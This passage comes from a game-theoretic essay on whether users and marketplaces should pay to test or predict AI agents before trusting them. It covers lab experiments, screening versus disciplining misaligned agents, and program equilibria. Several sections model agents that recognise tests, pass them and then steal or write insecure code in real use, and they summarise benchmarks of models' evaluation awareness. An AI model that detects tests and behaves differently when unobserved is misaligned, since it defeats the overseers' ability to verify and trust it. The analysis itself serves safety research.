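| 50 | Picks the start-up half the time, otherwise refuses | 50, 0 |
| 101 | Picks the start-up 99.5% of the time | 98.8, 71.1 |
| 140 | Picks the start-up 80% of the time | 50, 71.1 |
| Above 180 | Never gets Alice's trust | 0, 0 |

Both players therefore want a price just above 100. Bob would also gain if the guessing game were riskier for him. If he lost 300 instead of 150 when Alice predicted his number, she could deter him by simulating only 15% of the time. She would then rob him less often, and he would average about 84.

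If the operator can restrict what the prediction covers, doing so works better than charging a high price. Suppose Alice can learn which project the agent will pick but neither the password nor the number. She would walk out of the guessing game and cooperate in the start-up, as in an ordinary trust game. At c = 2, she would average 96.7 and Bob 100, for a total of 196.7, compared with 169.8 at the best price above. A high price is useful mainly when nobody can separate the harmless part of a prediction from the harmful part.

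### Who should pay

In the trust game, Alice pays the whole cost of prediction, and Bob gets 20 at any price between the two breakpoints. If they are already in the good equilibrium, he has no reason to help her pay.

Suppose a prediction really costs k to produce, Alice pays c, and a marketplace covers the difference. At any price between 0 and 16.7, the three of them together get

40 − 0.4c − 0.8k.

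The middle term is the profit lost to dishonest agents, and the last term is the cost of running a prediction four times in five. For each dollar the marketplace takes off the price, Alice gains $1.20 on average and the marketplace pays $0.80. The other $0.40 comes from less theft. With k = 2, the total is 37.6 if Alice pays the full cost and approaches 38.4 as her price approaches zero. If the price goes below zero, she runs a prediction every time, and the total falls to 38 because the additional predictions add cost without reducing theft.

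A negative price has the advantage of removing the equilibrium in which Alice walks out. If mutual distrust is a real danger, that is worth $400 per deal, the difference between $38,400 and $38,000.

By contrast, a company that owns the only testing tool earns the most by charging just under 16.7, because Alice checks equally often at every price up to 16.7. At that price, Alice is left with almost nothing, and Bob's agent steals in nearly one deal out of six.

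Bob should contribute when predictions would otherwise be too expensive for Alice. If the price k is 18, Alice walks out and both get 0. If Bob pays 2 towards each prediction, her price falls to 16 and the good equilibrium becomes possible. In that equilibrium, Bob averages 18.4 after his contributions and Alice averages 0.8. Bob could also make the prediction itself cheaper, as in the 2023 paper, where the company behind the agent shares some of the agent's source code so that Alice can hire a programmer to test it.

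Bob's willingness to pay doesn't show that prediction is good for Alice. In the commitment game, he would pay her to look at his agent because, if she looks, he gets the better deal and she gets the worse one.

Anyone who subsidises predictions also has to make sure that Alice makes them. If she always simulates, Bob always sends an honest agent, so she knows the result before she starts. She would then rather collect the subsidy, glance at the code and report that she has simulated it. If the funder can't tell the difference, she gets the subsidy whether or not she simulates. Simulating still costs her k, so she and Bob play the simulation game as if there were no subsidy, and Bob's agent steals as often as before.

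The funder could instead pay Alice a bounty b for each thief she catches and can prove to be one. She is then indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when

(100 + b)d = c.

With b = 3 and c = 2, theft falls only slightly, from 2% to 1.94%. But the bounty also removes the equilibrium in which Alice walks out. If she expected only thieves, she would start checking, because catching one would earn her 3 at a cost of 2. Bob would then have a reason to send honest agents. In the good equilibrium she catches few thieves, so the bounty costs the funder only about $47 per deal. The bounty must not exceed the fee plus the 40 that an honest deal earns, or Alice and Bob could do better by staging thefts and sharing the reward.

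### Why a follower may never pay to look

Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) shows that, in equilibria where no player randomises, the leader loses the advantage of moving first if the follower sees the leader's action with even slight noise.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this result with a game modelled on two competing firms. Their payoffs, in German marks with the leader's first, were:

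| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses high output | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses moderate output | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower cannot see the leader's choice, the leader chooses moderate output, which is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower stands firm, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the choice perfectly, the leader chooses high output, the follower gives way, and the leader gets 4.80.

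Suppose that the follower receives a report that is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain that the leader has chosen high output, she will treat a report of moderate output as an error and still give way. But then the leader can earn 6.40 by switching to moderate output, because the follower's behaviour won't change. High output therefore cannot be an equilibrium without randomising, however rare the errors are.

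Vardy found that charging the follower a fee to see the leader's choice removes the leader's advantage from moving first, just as noise does, because a follower who is certain of that choice won't pay to see it. In the contests that Morgan and Várdy studied, this advantage disappears even when the rivals can choose whether to move early or late.

Randomising restores the advantage in games with a short list of actions. In Huck and Müller's game with an error rate e, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses high output with probability 1 − e. The follower always gives way after a report of high output. After a report of moderate output, she gives way with probability

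(1 − 4e)/(2 − 4e).

At e = 0.01, the leader chooses high output 99% of the time, and the follower gives way after 49% of reports of moderate output. Such a report is now equally likely to be true or an error, because the leader deviates from high output as often as the report is wrong, so the follower has a reason not to dismiss it as an error. Van Damme and Hurkens proved in 1997 that, under some regularity conditions, every game of this kind has an equilibrium that approaches the leader's best outcome as the noise disappears.

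The positive results for trust games rely on the same mechanism, except that Bob occasionally steals, whereas the leader occasionally chooses a moderate output. The economists and Kovařík and colleagues therefore agree about the mathematics, and the open question is which equilibrium real players would reach.

Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how rational players choose between equilibria selects the one that preserves commitment. But Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes that Oechssler and Schlag considered lead to the outcome without commitment.

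In Huck and Müller's game, the follower's payoff falls from 4.80 to 2.40 when the leader can commit. In the trust game, however, Alice gains from Bob's commitment, so she would welcome any arrangement that makes it credible that she will look.

### What could keep the follower looking

Morgan and Várdy describe a case, which they call a tournament, where looking is still valuable even though the leader doesn't randomise. The follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort, as when a long jumper sees how far a rival jumped but not how hard the rival tried. Because luck affects the distance, the follower learns something even if the leader's effort was entirely predictable. If the price of looking is low enough, the follower pays it, and commitment keeps its full value.

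In the trust game, software faults could take the place of luck. Suppose Bob tries to build an honest agent, but 3% of such agents steal because of faults he can't foresee. At c = 2, Alice earns 17.4 by checking every agent and 16.4 by trusting blindly, so she always checks. Bob then has no reason to build a thief on purpose, so neither player randomises, and Bob averages 19.4. If the fault rate were below 2%, Bob would have to build a thief on purpose some of the time to give Alice a reason to check.

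Private information can have the same effect as faults. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite Maggi, who showed in 1999 that noise does much less damage to commitment if only the leader knows something that affects his best choice, such as his costs. The follower can work out what each type of leader would do but not which type she faces, so she still wants to observe his choice.

*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that mistakes can also restore the value of commitment. It uses a model called quantal-response equilibrium, in which players make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. Because the leader might have made a mistake, the follower can't be sure what the leader did, so paying to look is worthwhile if the price is low enough.

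Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also point out that commitment can work even if the follower has no doubts, as long as she doesn't choose whether she sees the leader's action. In their example of two competing firms, she sees it with a fixed probability. The leader acts as though she were certain to see it if that probability is at least 3/4, and as though she never would if it is at most 2/3. In between, he randomises.

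A marketplace could use this idea in the trust game by testing slightly more than 80% of agents at random and showing Alice the results. A thief would then earn Bob less than an honest agent, even if Alice trusted every untested agent. Bob would therefore always send an honest agent, and Alice could safely trust the untested ones too. With k = 2, the total would be about 38.4, as high as with the best subsidy, and the equilibrium in which Alice walks out would disappear.

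Alice can't achieve this alone, because she would be tempted to save money by skipping tests that she expects every agent to pass. The marketplace would be tempted too, so it would need a reason to keep testing, such as a contract that obliges it to publish its results.

### How people behave in the laboratory

Huck and Müller ran their game with 120 economics students, divided equally among three noise levels. Each student kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The students drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether a report would be wrong. Huck and Müller then ran a longer session with another 22 people at the highest noise level.

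| Wrong reports | Rounds | Leaders choosing high output, first round | Last round | High output and follower gives way, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% |

With 10% noise, most leaders began with moderate output, as in the equilibrium without commitment. But they learned to choose high output because followers believed the reports. In the rounds with noise, followers received 212 reports of high output and stood firm after only 16 of them. Huck and Müller conclude that leaders keep their advantage despite the noise, and that experienced leaders choose high output about as often as in the equilibrium with randomising. The evidence on followers is weaker, partly because few of them received a report of moderate output. Oddly, there was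 no improvement without noise, and Huck and Müller suspect that some students got bored and tried something different.

The reports were free, so this experiment cannot show whether people would pay for them. Morgan and Várdy (2004) tested that in another experiment, where followers had to pay to see the leader's choice. Poulsen (2007) reports in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* that leaders kept their advantage when looking was cheap, but followers less often paid to look as the cost rose. Overall, the subjects did not play the equilibrium in which players randomise. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer add that leaders lost their advantage when the cost was high.

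In theory, Alice checks 80% of agents whether c = 2 or c = 15. If real users check less as the price rises, their rate could fall below 80% well before the price reaches 16.7, the highest at which the equilibrium exists, and Bob would then do best to steal every time. A marketplace should therefore set its price well below that limit and track how often its users run checks.

Poulsen's own experiment shows that people can also look too much. Two players divided 100 points. Player A made a demand, and player B could choose whether to see it before making their own. If the demands totaled more than 100, both got nothing. Looking was free, but it put B in a weak position, because A could demand most of the points and expect B to settle for the rest. B could do better by visibly refusing to look, since an equal split then became the obvious choice.

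The 254 subjects played for 15 rounds under one of four sets of rules. One group had no choice about looking. The others differed in whether A could see B's decision and in when B made it:

| Rules for B | Share who looked, average over all rounds |
|---|---|
| Decides first, and A sees the decision | 29.3% |
| Decides first, and A does not see the decision | 81.8% |
| Decides after A has made a demand | 88.8% |

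When A could see whether B looked, more than 60% of the B players looked at first, but fewer than 15% did so by the end. Those who looked earned about 31 points per round, compared with about 46 for those who didn't. Poulsen suggests that people start out believing that information is always good and need time to unlearn this. When A could not see whether B looked, refusing to look could not influence A's demand, so B players had nothing to unlearn.

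Alice, like B in the commitment game, would gain by visibly giving up the chance to look at Bob's agent. Poulsen's results suggest that people in her position can learn this, but that a new user would probably look and get the worse deal.

Poulsen also describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters that is closer to the trust game. A peasant decided how much to invest, and a dictator decided how much of the return to tax. When the dictator had to set the tax rate first and the peasant could see it, the players achieved twice as much of the possible gain. But the peasant did not have to pay to see the rate. None of these experiments combines a trust game with a fee for looking, and all the players were people.

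### Paying for accuracy instead of certainty

Real tests of AI agents sometimes give wrong results, and better tests usually cost more. Solan and Yariv's model of espionage, in which one player buys noisy information about the other's decisions, is closer to this than the simulation game.

Suppose Alice can buy a test that gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the agent is honest or a thief. She trusts agents that pass and turns away those that fail. The same indifference conditions as before give

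Alice tests with probability 80/(100 − 120e)

Bob's agent defects with probability (c + 20e)/(100 − 80e).

Each percentage point of error therefore affects theft about as much as adding $200 to the fee, because Alice loses $20,000 whenever she turns away an honest agent. If e is above 1/6, the test can't deter Bob at any price, since he would gain by sending a thief even if Alice tested every agent.

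If several tests are for sale, Alice buys the one that is worth its price at the lowest rate of theft. That test may not be the best one for both players together. Compare an exact test at a price of 2 with a rough one that costs 0.5 and is wrong 5% of the time:

| Test | Alice tests | Bob's agent defects | Alice, Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, c = 2 | 80% | 2% | 17.6, 20 | 37.6 |
| Rough, c = 0.5 | 85% | 1.6% | 18.1, 19.1 | 37.3 |

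If both tests are available, Alice chooses the rough one. The total is then lower than with the exact test, because the rough test sometimes rejects Bob's honest agents and Alice doesn't fully take that loss into account. Unlike in the earlier case, Bob now has a reason to help her pay. If he contributes 0.5 towards each exact test, her price falls to 1.5 and she prefers it to the rough one. Both then gain, with Alice averaging 18.2 and Bob averaging 19.6 after his contributions.

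A test can also fail by giving no answer. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) studies this case. Its source of information, called an oracle, answers correctly or not at all, and the buyer can pay more for a higher chance of an answer.

To see how such an oracle would affect the trust game, suppose it charges Kr² to answer with probability r, where K is the price of a guaranteed answer. The formula is invented, but it reflects the idea that the last few percentage points of reliability cost the most.

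| Price of a certain answer, K | Chance of an answer Alice buys | Bob's agent defects | Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 16.7% | 3.5, 10.4 |
| 15 | 56% | 16.7% | 4.6, 13.9 |
| 10 | 80% | 16% | 7.2, 20 |
| 5 | 80% | 8% | 13.6, 20 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.2% | 17.4, 20 |

When information is expensive, Alice would buy too little to deter theft if she always trusted the agent when the oracle gave no answer. She therefore sometimes walks out in that case, and Bob's theft rate stays at 1/6, where she is indifferent between trusting and leaving. As the price falls, she buys more information and both players gain. Once K is below about 10.4, she buys an 80% chance of an answer, which is enough to deter Bob by itself. Further price cuts make his agent more honest, but she does not buy more information.

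Young and Belmonte find the same alternation in their games. When the price of information falls, the buyer buys more of it in some price ranges, while in others the other player chooses safer actions. An operator who cuts the price of testing and sees no increase in tests should therefore check whether theft has fallen before concluding that the subsidy failed.

Bob may also be able to reveal only part of what his agent will do, such as a limit on its spending. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can commit only to a set of actions and choose within it later. If the sets are non-overlapping ranges that together cover everything the leader could do, the leader's payoff lies between his payoffs with no commitment and with full commitment. So a partial guarantee of this kind can't leave Bob worse off than no guarantee, provided Alice can see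 it without paying.

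## Testing whether a real AI agent fits the assumptions

The theorems of Kovařík and colleagues assume that Alice tests the same agent she later deals with, that the agent cannot tell a test from reality, that the prediction is accurate, and that Bob chooses his agent strategically, knowing that Alice may check it. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

### What happens when an assumption fails

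Bob can change the agent between the test and the deal. He may do so innocently, for example by switching to a newer language model or rewriting the agent's instructions. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a later firmware update. If Alice has the agent's files, she can check that the agent hasn't changed since she tested it. If the agent runs on Bob's server, she can only repeat some of her test questions and see whether the answers have changed.

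Suppose that in a fraction w of deals, Bob can swap an honest agent for a thief after testing has ended. He will take every chance, because the swap raises his payoff from 20 to 100 at no risk. At c = 2, Alice then averages 17.6 − 117.6w. She loses almost 1.2 for each percentage point of w, and once w exceeds about 15%, she does better to walk out.

An agent that recognises tests can pass them and then behave differently. If this happens, approved agents will steal more often in real deals than the tests predicted. The agent doesn't have to be clever to do this. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests. In the trust game, a thief that passes its test with probability r earns Bob 100r on average even if Alice tests every agent, while an honest agent earns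 him 20. Once thieves pass more than one time in five, a single test no longer deters him.

Predictions can also be wrong by accident, so that some honest agents fail Alice's test and some thieves pass. The test stops deterring Bob if these errors are too frequent. However, he doesn't control how often they happen, whereas if his agent randomises, he chooses how often a test run will differ from the real one.

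Finally, Bob may not be strategic, either because he doesn't know how his agent will behave or because he never thinks about whether Alice will check it. Prediction can still help Alice avoid agents that steal, but it no longer gives developers a reason to build better ones. Suppose that 10% of agents steal because of careless design, and that no developer reacts to checks. At c = 2, Alice's average payoff is 8 if she trusts blindly and 16 if she checks, while Bob's falls from 28 to 18. A marketplace could find out whether developers respond to checks by testing a larger share of agents and seeing whether theft falls.

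### An agent tested once before it handles money

*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why it matters whether the agent can recognise a test. An AI agent manages a user's money. It gets a payoff of 1 if it invests the money and 3 if it steals it. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation. If it steals there, the user never hands over the money and the agent gets 0.

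The agent cannot tell the simulation from reality, and in the real run it does not remember having been in the simulation. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. The agent must therefore steal with the same probability p in both runs. It passes the test with probability 1 − p, and then earns (1 − p) + 3p = 1 + 2p on average. Its overall average is

(1 − p)(1 + 2p) = 1 + p − 2p².

The slope of this expression is 1 − 4p, which is zero at p = 1/4. The agent therefore steals a quarter of the time and averages 3/4 × 3/2 = 9/8, slightly more than the 1 it would get by always investing. The test catches the agent with probability 1/4, and passing does not make the agent any less likely to steal afterward.

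With n tests, the agent maximises (1 − p)ⁿ(1 + 2p). The slope has the same sign as

2 − n − 2(n + 1)p.

For n = 2 this is −6p, which is negative for any p above zero, so the agent does best never to steal. The reason is easiest to see when the probability of theft is very small. Stealing instead of investing gains the agent 2 in the real run, but each test adds an equal chance of losing a deal worth 1, so two tests are enough to cancel the gain.

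If the agent can recognise tests, it can choose one action for tests and another for reality, so it invests in every test, steals the real money and gets 3. No number of tests deters the theft, and the user is worse off than someone who never hands over any money.

The same calculation applies to Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice commits to running Bob's agent n times and trusting it only if it cooperates every time. The agent makes a fresh random choice in each run and cannot tell which run is real. If it cooperates with probability q, Bob's average payoff is qⁿ(100 − 80q). His best choice of q is 1.25n/(n + 1), capped at 1.

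| Tests | Agent cooperates | Agent passes every test | Alice before fees, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% | −15.6, 31.3 |
| 2 | 83.3% | 69.4% | 0, 23.1 |
| 3 | 93.8% | 82.4% | 10.3, 20.6 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 20, 20 |

If Alice trusts every agent that passes, running one test leaves her worse off than running none. Running four tests makes honesty Bob's best choice. At 2 per test, she pays 8 and keeps 12, provided she can commit to running all four.

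### Screening and disciplining

Tests like these weed out bad agents before anyone relies on them, which *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) calls screening. They also make the bad agents that get through behave better, because such an agent never knows whether it is still in a test. The paper calls this disciplining.

In the model, a deployer does not know whether an AI agent is aligned, meaning that it shares her preferences, or misaligned. She gains G if the agent takes the good action in deployment and loses 1 if it takes the bad one. A misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one, so it would rather not be deployed than take the good action. If she doesn't deploy the agent, both get 0. Testing doesn't reduce her payoff, and the agent has imperfect recall.

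Suppose she deploys only agents that take the good action in all N tests. A misaligned agent then does best to take the good action with probability

N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 1 and one test, the agent behaves well 25% of the time and passes 25% of the time. With five tests, it behaves well 42% of the time but passes only 1.3% of the time. With ten, it behaves well 45% of the time and passes 0.04% of the time. Adding tests makes the agent behave well more often, but it still fails more often because it has to behave well in every test to pass.

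The deployer can sometimes do better by disciplining misaligned agents than by screening them all out. Suppose R is 3 and G is 1. A misaligned agent would then accept deployment even if it had to behave well almost three quarters of the time. The deployer can run a very large number of tests and set the pass mark just below 75%. A misaligned agent will aim slightly above the mark and pass almost every time. She earns about 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 from it, compared with nothing if she had turned it away. If half of all agents are misaligned, she averages 0.75 with this policy and 0.5 with perfect screening. Chen and colleagues prove that disciplining beats screening whenever R is greater than 1/G.

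Disciplining agents to this degree requires the deployer to commit in advance. If misaligned agents were worth deploying, a deployer without a commitment would deploy every agent regardless of the test results, and the agents would have no reason to behave well. Screening doesn't require commitment. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will screen out nearly all misaligned agents even if the deployer decides afresh at every step.

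Without erasing an agent's memory, the deployer could also keep it unsure whether it is being tested by choosing the number of tests at random. This works as well as imperfect recall if she can commit to the random draw, but fails completely if she can't. In the last possible round, the agent knows that the money is real and misbehaves. The deployer foresees this and refuses to deploy in that round, which makes the previous round the last one. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

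Unlike the misaligned agent, Bob would rather have an honest deal than none. Chen and colleagues find that a limited number of tests makes agents like him behave perfectly. Their formula gives two tests for the agent that invests or steals and four for the trust game, in line with the calculations above. The important difference is that Alice, unlike the deployer in their model, has to pay for her tests and so has a reason to skip them.

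### A thousand tests for a coding assistant

Kovařík and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to an AI coding assistant that might deliberately write insecure code. Its developer runs 1,000 tests and, if no insecure code appears, releases the assistant for 10,000 real tasks. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. The table shows the results under three models of a misaligned assistant.

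| Misaligned assistant | Passes all tests | Insecure programs after release |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Chooses its rate and recognises tests | 100% | 10,000 |
| Chooses its rate but can't recognise tests | 37% | 10 |

With a fixed rate, a clean record would reduce the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this the naive safety case because it treats the assistant as a faulty machine that never adapts to the test. If the assistant recognises every test, a clean record leaves the chance at 50%.

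In the remaining row, the tests are perfect, and the assistant gets 1 for each insecure program and nothing for honest work. It misbehaves about once in 1,000 tasks. A clean record reduces the chance of misalignment only to about 27%, but a misaligned assistant that passes does a thousandth of the damage it could do if it recognised tests. If an honest program were worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as an insecure one, it would never misbehave. Test designers therefore need to know what the agent or its owner would lose by failing.

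More tests do not always help. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent that occasionally sees a sign that could appear only in real use. If such signs are likely enough, the agent behaves perfectly until it sees one. In the trust game, suppose Bob's agent sees a sign in a fraction Q of real deals and steals only then. No number of tests will reveal this. Alice averages 20 − 120Q before fees, so she should walk out if Q is above 1/6. She would do better to remove the signs than to buy more tests, for example by changing both the tests and the real deals so that they look alike.

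A test also catches only the harm the tester can recognise. If Alice checks for theft but can't tell a fair fee from an inflated one, a selfish agent will inflate its fees whether or not it believes she is testing it. Kovařík and colleagues stress that these models are simplified, and that applying a model's results to an agent that doesn't fit the model's assumptions can be misleading.

### How well current models recognise tests

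The best broad measurement comes from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). It contains 746 records of language models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including both chats and longer tasks with tools. Li and colleagues asked 12 models whether each record came from an evaluation. Each model answered up to five differently worded questions, chosen to bring out its best performance.

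AUROC measures how well a model distinguishes evaluations from real use. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors. OpenAI's result rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Developers have released stronger models since, so the best current figure is probably higher.

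These results measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The limit may also be higher for the kind of agent that Alice would test. Li and colleagues report that an earlier study by Needham and colleagues found an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall, but up to 0.95 for records of agents carrying out tasks.

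An AUROC can be turned into a rough number of tests for the trust game. Suppose Bob's agent suspects a test in a share r of tests and, wrongly, in a share f of real deals, independently each time. Bob considers having it steal with a small probability x whenever it suspects nothing. This gains him 80(1 − f)x in the real deal. Over n tests, it also creates a chance of about n(1 − r)x that he loses a deal worth 20. Honesty is therefore his best choice if

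n ≥ 4(1 − f)/(1 − r).

If a model cannot recognise tests, r equals f and the answer is still four tests. We can find r for a real model by assuming that its scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width, and that it wrongly suspects a test in 10% of real deals.

| AUROC | Tests recognised | Tests needed | Alice after fees, at 2 per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 4 | 12 |
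| 0.76 | 39% | 6 | 8 |
| 0.89 | 67% | 12 | −4 |

At this price, Alice could afford to test an agent built on the study's weakest model but not one built on its strongest. If each test cost a few hundred dollars, she could afford both. These figures depend on how accurate the bell curves are, and they assume the agent makes full use of its suspicions.

Models may also suspect that they are being tested without being asked. One sign is a remark about being tested in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, which found such remarks in up to a third of the runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for the later Claude Sonnet 5 than for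 earlier models.

Counting remarks of this kind understates the problem, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of test awareness, which the models do not always put into words. Researchers can also look for this awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports it in about 29% of the records from the main set of behaviour tests.

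An agent's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm unless it changes what the agent does, and there is evidence that it can. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened models' internal signals linked to test awareness, which changed how the models behaved on safety tests. But a developer's own tests often involve far-fetched scenarios, so an ordinary loan may arouse less suspicion.

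Alice's test material matters as much as the model. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview classed some standard benchmarks as evaluations more than 83% of the time, so she should build her tests from records of real deals. She should also measure test recognition for the particular agent. Li and colleagues found that all the models they tested rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than those written by other models, and that which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores.

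### Actions or probabilities

A language model produces text in small pieces. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software around it usually draws one at random. A copy would repeat the original's choices exactly only if it had the same model, input and random numbers. Even then, tiny rounding differences between computers can change one word and then everything after it. Alice's copy also has to answer a made-up deal, which will differ from the real one in its dates, names and amounts.

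The assumption that predictions give probabilities therefore fits most current agents better, especially those that run on Bob's server. The main reason is how the agents work, but the assumption is also safer when Bob is strategic, because he can add private randomness whenever it benefits him, as it does in the trust game. Even if a language model is bad at choosing at random, the program around it can draw a random number and instruct the model accordingly.

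The assumption of exact prediction still fits in two cases. In the first, Bob fixes the important decision in ordinary code or gives Alice the random numbers in a way she can verify. In the second, the agent behaves so consistently that the probability of each action is close to 0 or 1. Most of the language models in the *CoopEval* experiments behaved this consistently, and anyone could have predicted, without running a copy, that they would defect. But consistency in a model that nobody has tuned for the game is weak evidence about an agent whose owner gains by making it steal occasionally.

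To check an agent's consistency, an analyst can give it the same deal many times and count the different decisions. To check whether it can keep a secret by randomising, she can have it choose 1,000 four-letter passwords. If each of the 456,976 possible passwords is equally likely, she should expect about one matching pair. Dozens of matching pairs would mean that a thief with a copy of the agent could make a good guess at its password.

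Running copies gives Alice only a sample of the agent's decisions, not the probabilities behind them. She needs 17 cooperative runs in a row to be 95% confident that an agent cooperates more than 5/6 of the time. In the game with partial trust, the careful agent cooperates 88% of the time and the sloppy one 71%. She would need about 60 runs to tell them apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

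Knowing less can help Alice. Suppose that a marketplace sells five independent runs as a single package at a price of 2, that the agent can't recognise them, and that Alice trusts an agent only if it cooperates in all five. In one equilibrium, both players behave and earn as they would under exact prediction, with payoffs of 17.6 for Alice and 20 for Bob. An agent that cooperates 95% of the time would earn Bob only 19.7, because it often fails to cooperate in at least one of the five runs.

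If Alice knew that the agent's rate was exactly 95%, she would accept it, and Bob would keep lowering the rate until she had nothing left to gain. She learns much less from seeing one failure in five runs. She expects only fully honest agents and thieves, and neither would produce that result, so she can reasonably suspect that the agent is not worth trusting and walk out.

The package has to contain at least five runs. With four, the 95% agent would earn Bob 20.4. Alice must also be unable to buy a single run for less than the package. If she could, she would buy only one, because one run is enough to tell an honest agent from a thief, and Bob could then profit from an agent that cooperates half the time. Honest agents must also almost never fail by accident. If one in a hundred of their runs went wrong, a single failure would usually come from an honest agent, and Alice would do better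 to overlook it. Bob could then lower his agent's cooperation rate again, unless the marketplace enforced the rule for her.

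## Letting both agents predict each other

So far, Bob's agent has been the only one anyone could predict. If Alice also acts through an agent, each agent can examine the other before it moves. Most researchers who study this case assume that examining the other agent costs nothing, so they focus on which outcomes the two agents can sustain rather than on who would pay for a prediction.

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

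| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player always earns more by defecting, so both get 1, with or without one-way prediction.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and chooses an action for its owner. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither owner could gain by submitting a different one. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes his main example, a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If Alice and Bob both submit this program, each gets 3. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1.

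This equilibrium is fragile. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that an extra space in one of the programs would break it. Alice and Bob would have to agree on the exact text in advance, which is difficult if they write complicated agents independently.

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which describes all the outcomes that equilibria can support. Any outcome can be a program equilibrium if it gives each player more than they could get while the other punishes them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a punished player can still get 1 by defecting, so the possible outcomes include both fair cooperation and lopsided deals. For example, Alice's program could always cooperate while Bob's cooperates only 60% of the time, giving her an average of 1.8 and him 3.8. She would accept this because his program defects against any other program she might submit.

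In the trust game, a punished player gets 0. Program equilibria can therefore give Alice and Bob any average payoffs inside the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 33.3), with Alice's payoff first. Some of these outcomes were impossible when Alice could buy only a prediction of Bob's probabilities, because she could not credibly threaten to reject a slightly dishonest agent. A program she has already submitted will carry out that threat. If it accepts only agents that cooperate at least 90% of the time, Bob does best to send a 90% agent, and Alice averages 8 while Bob averages 28.

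Bob can make demands too. If Alice's program requires 90% cooperation and Bob's agent cooperates only 5/6 of the time, there is no deal and both get 0. Mutual prediction lets the players commit to an agreement, but they still have to choose the same one.

### Programs that run each other

A less fragile program would respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written. Alice's program could run Bob's and cooperate only if it does. But if Bob submits the same kind of program, hers runs his, which runs hers, and so on, so neither ever produces an answer.

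Oesterheld solves this by adding one line that makes the program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε, without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its action. Eventually, one of the nested programs cooperates without running another. The program running it copies that action, as does every program above it, so both players are certain to cooperate.

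Each program in the chain ends it with probability ε, so the chain contains 1/ε programs on average. At ε = 0.05, the average is 20 programs, made up of the one that acts for its owner and 19 nested simulations. A smaller ε makes the chain longer but reduces what a defector can gain.

Suppose Alice submits this program and Bob's always defects. Her program cooperates only when it doesn't look, so Bob averages

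5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is less than the 3 he would get by cooperating as long as ε is below 1/2. But Bob can also randomise. If his program cooperates with probability q each time it runs, the run that Alice's program copies may differ from the run that determines his payoff. He then averages

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

Full cooperation is his best choice only if ε is at most 1/3.

| ε | Programs in the chain | Bob always defects | Bob's best average |
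|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 3, by always cooperating |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 | 3, by always cooperating |
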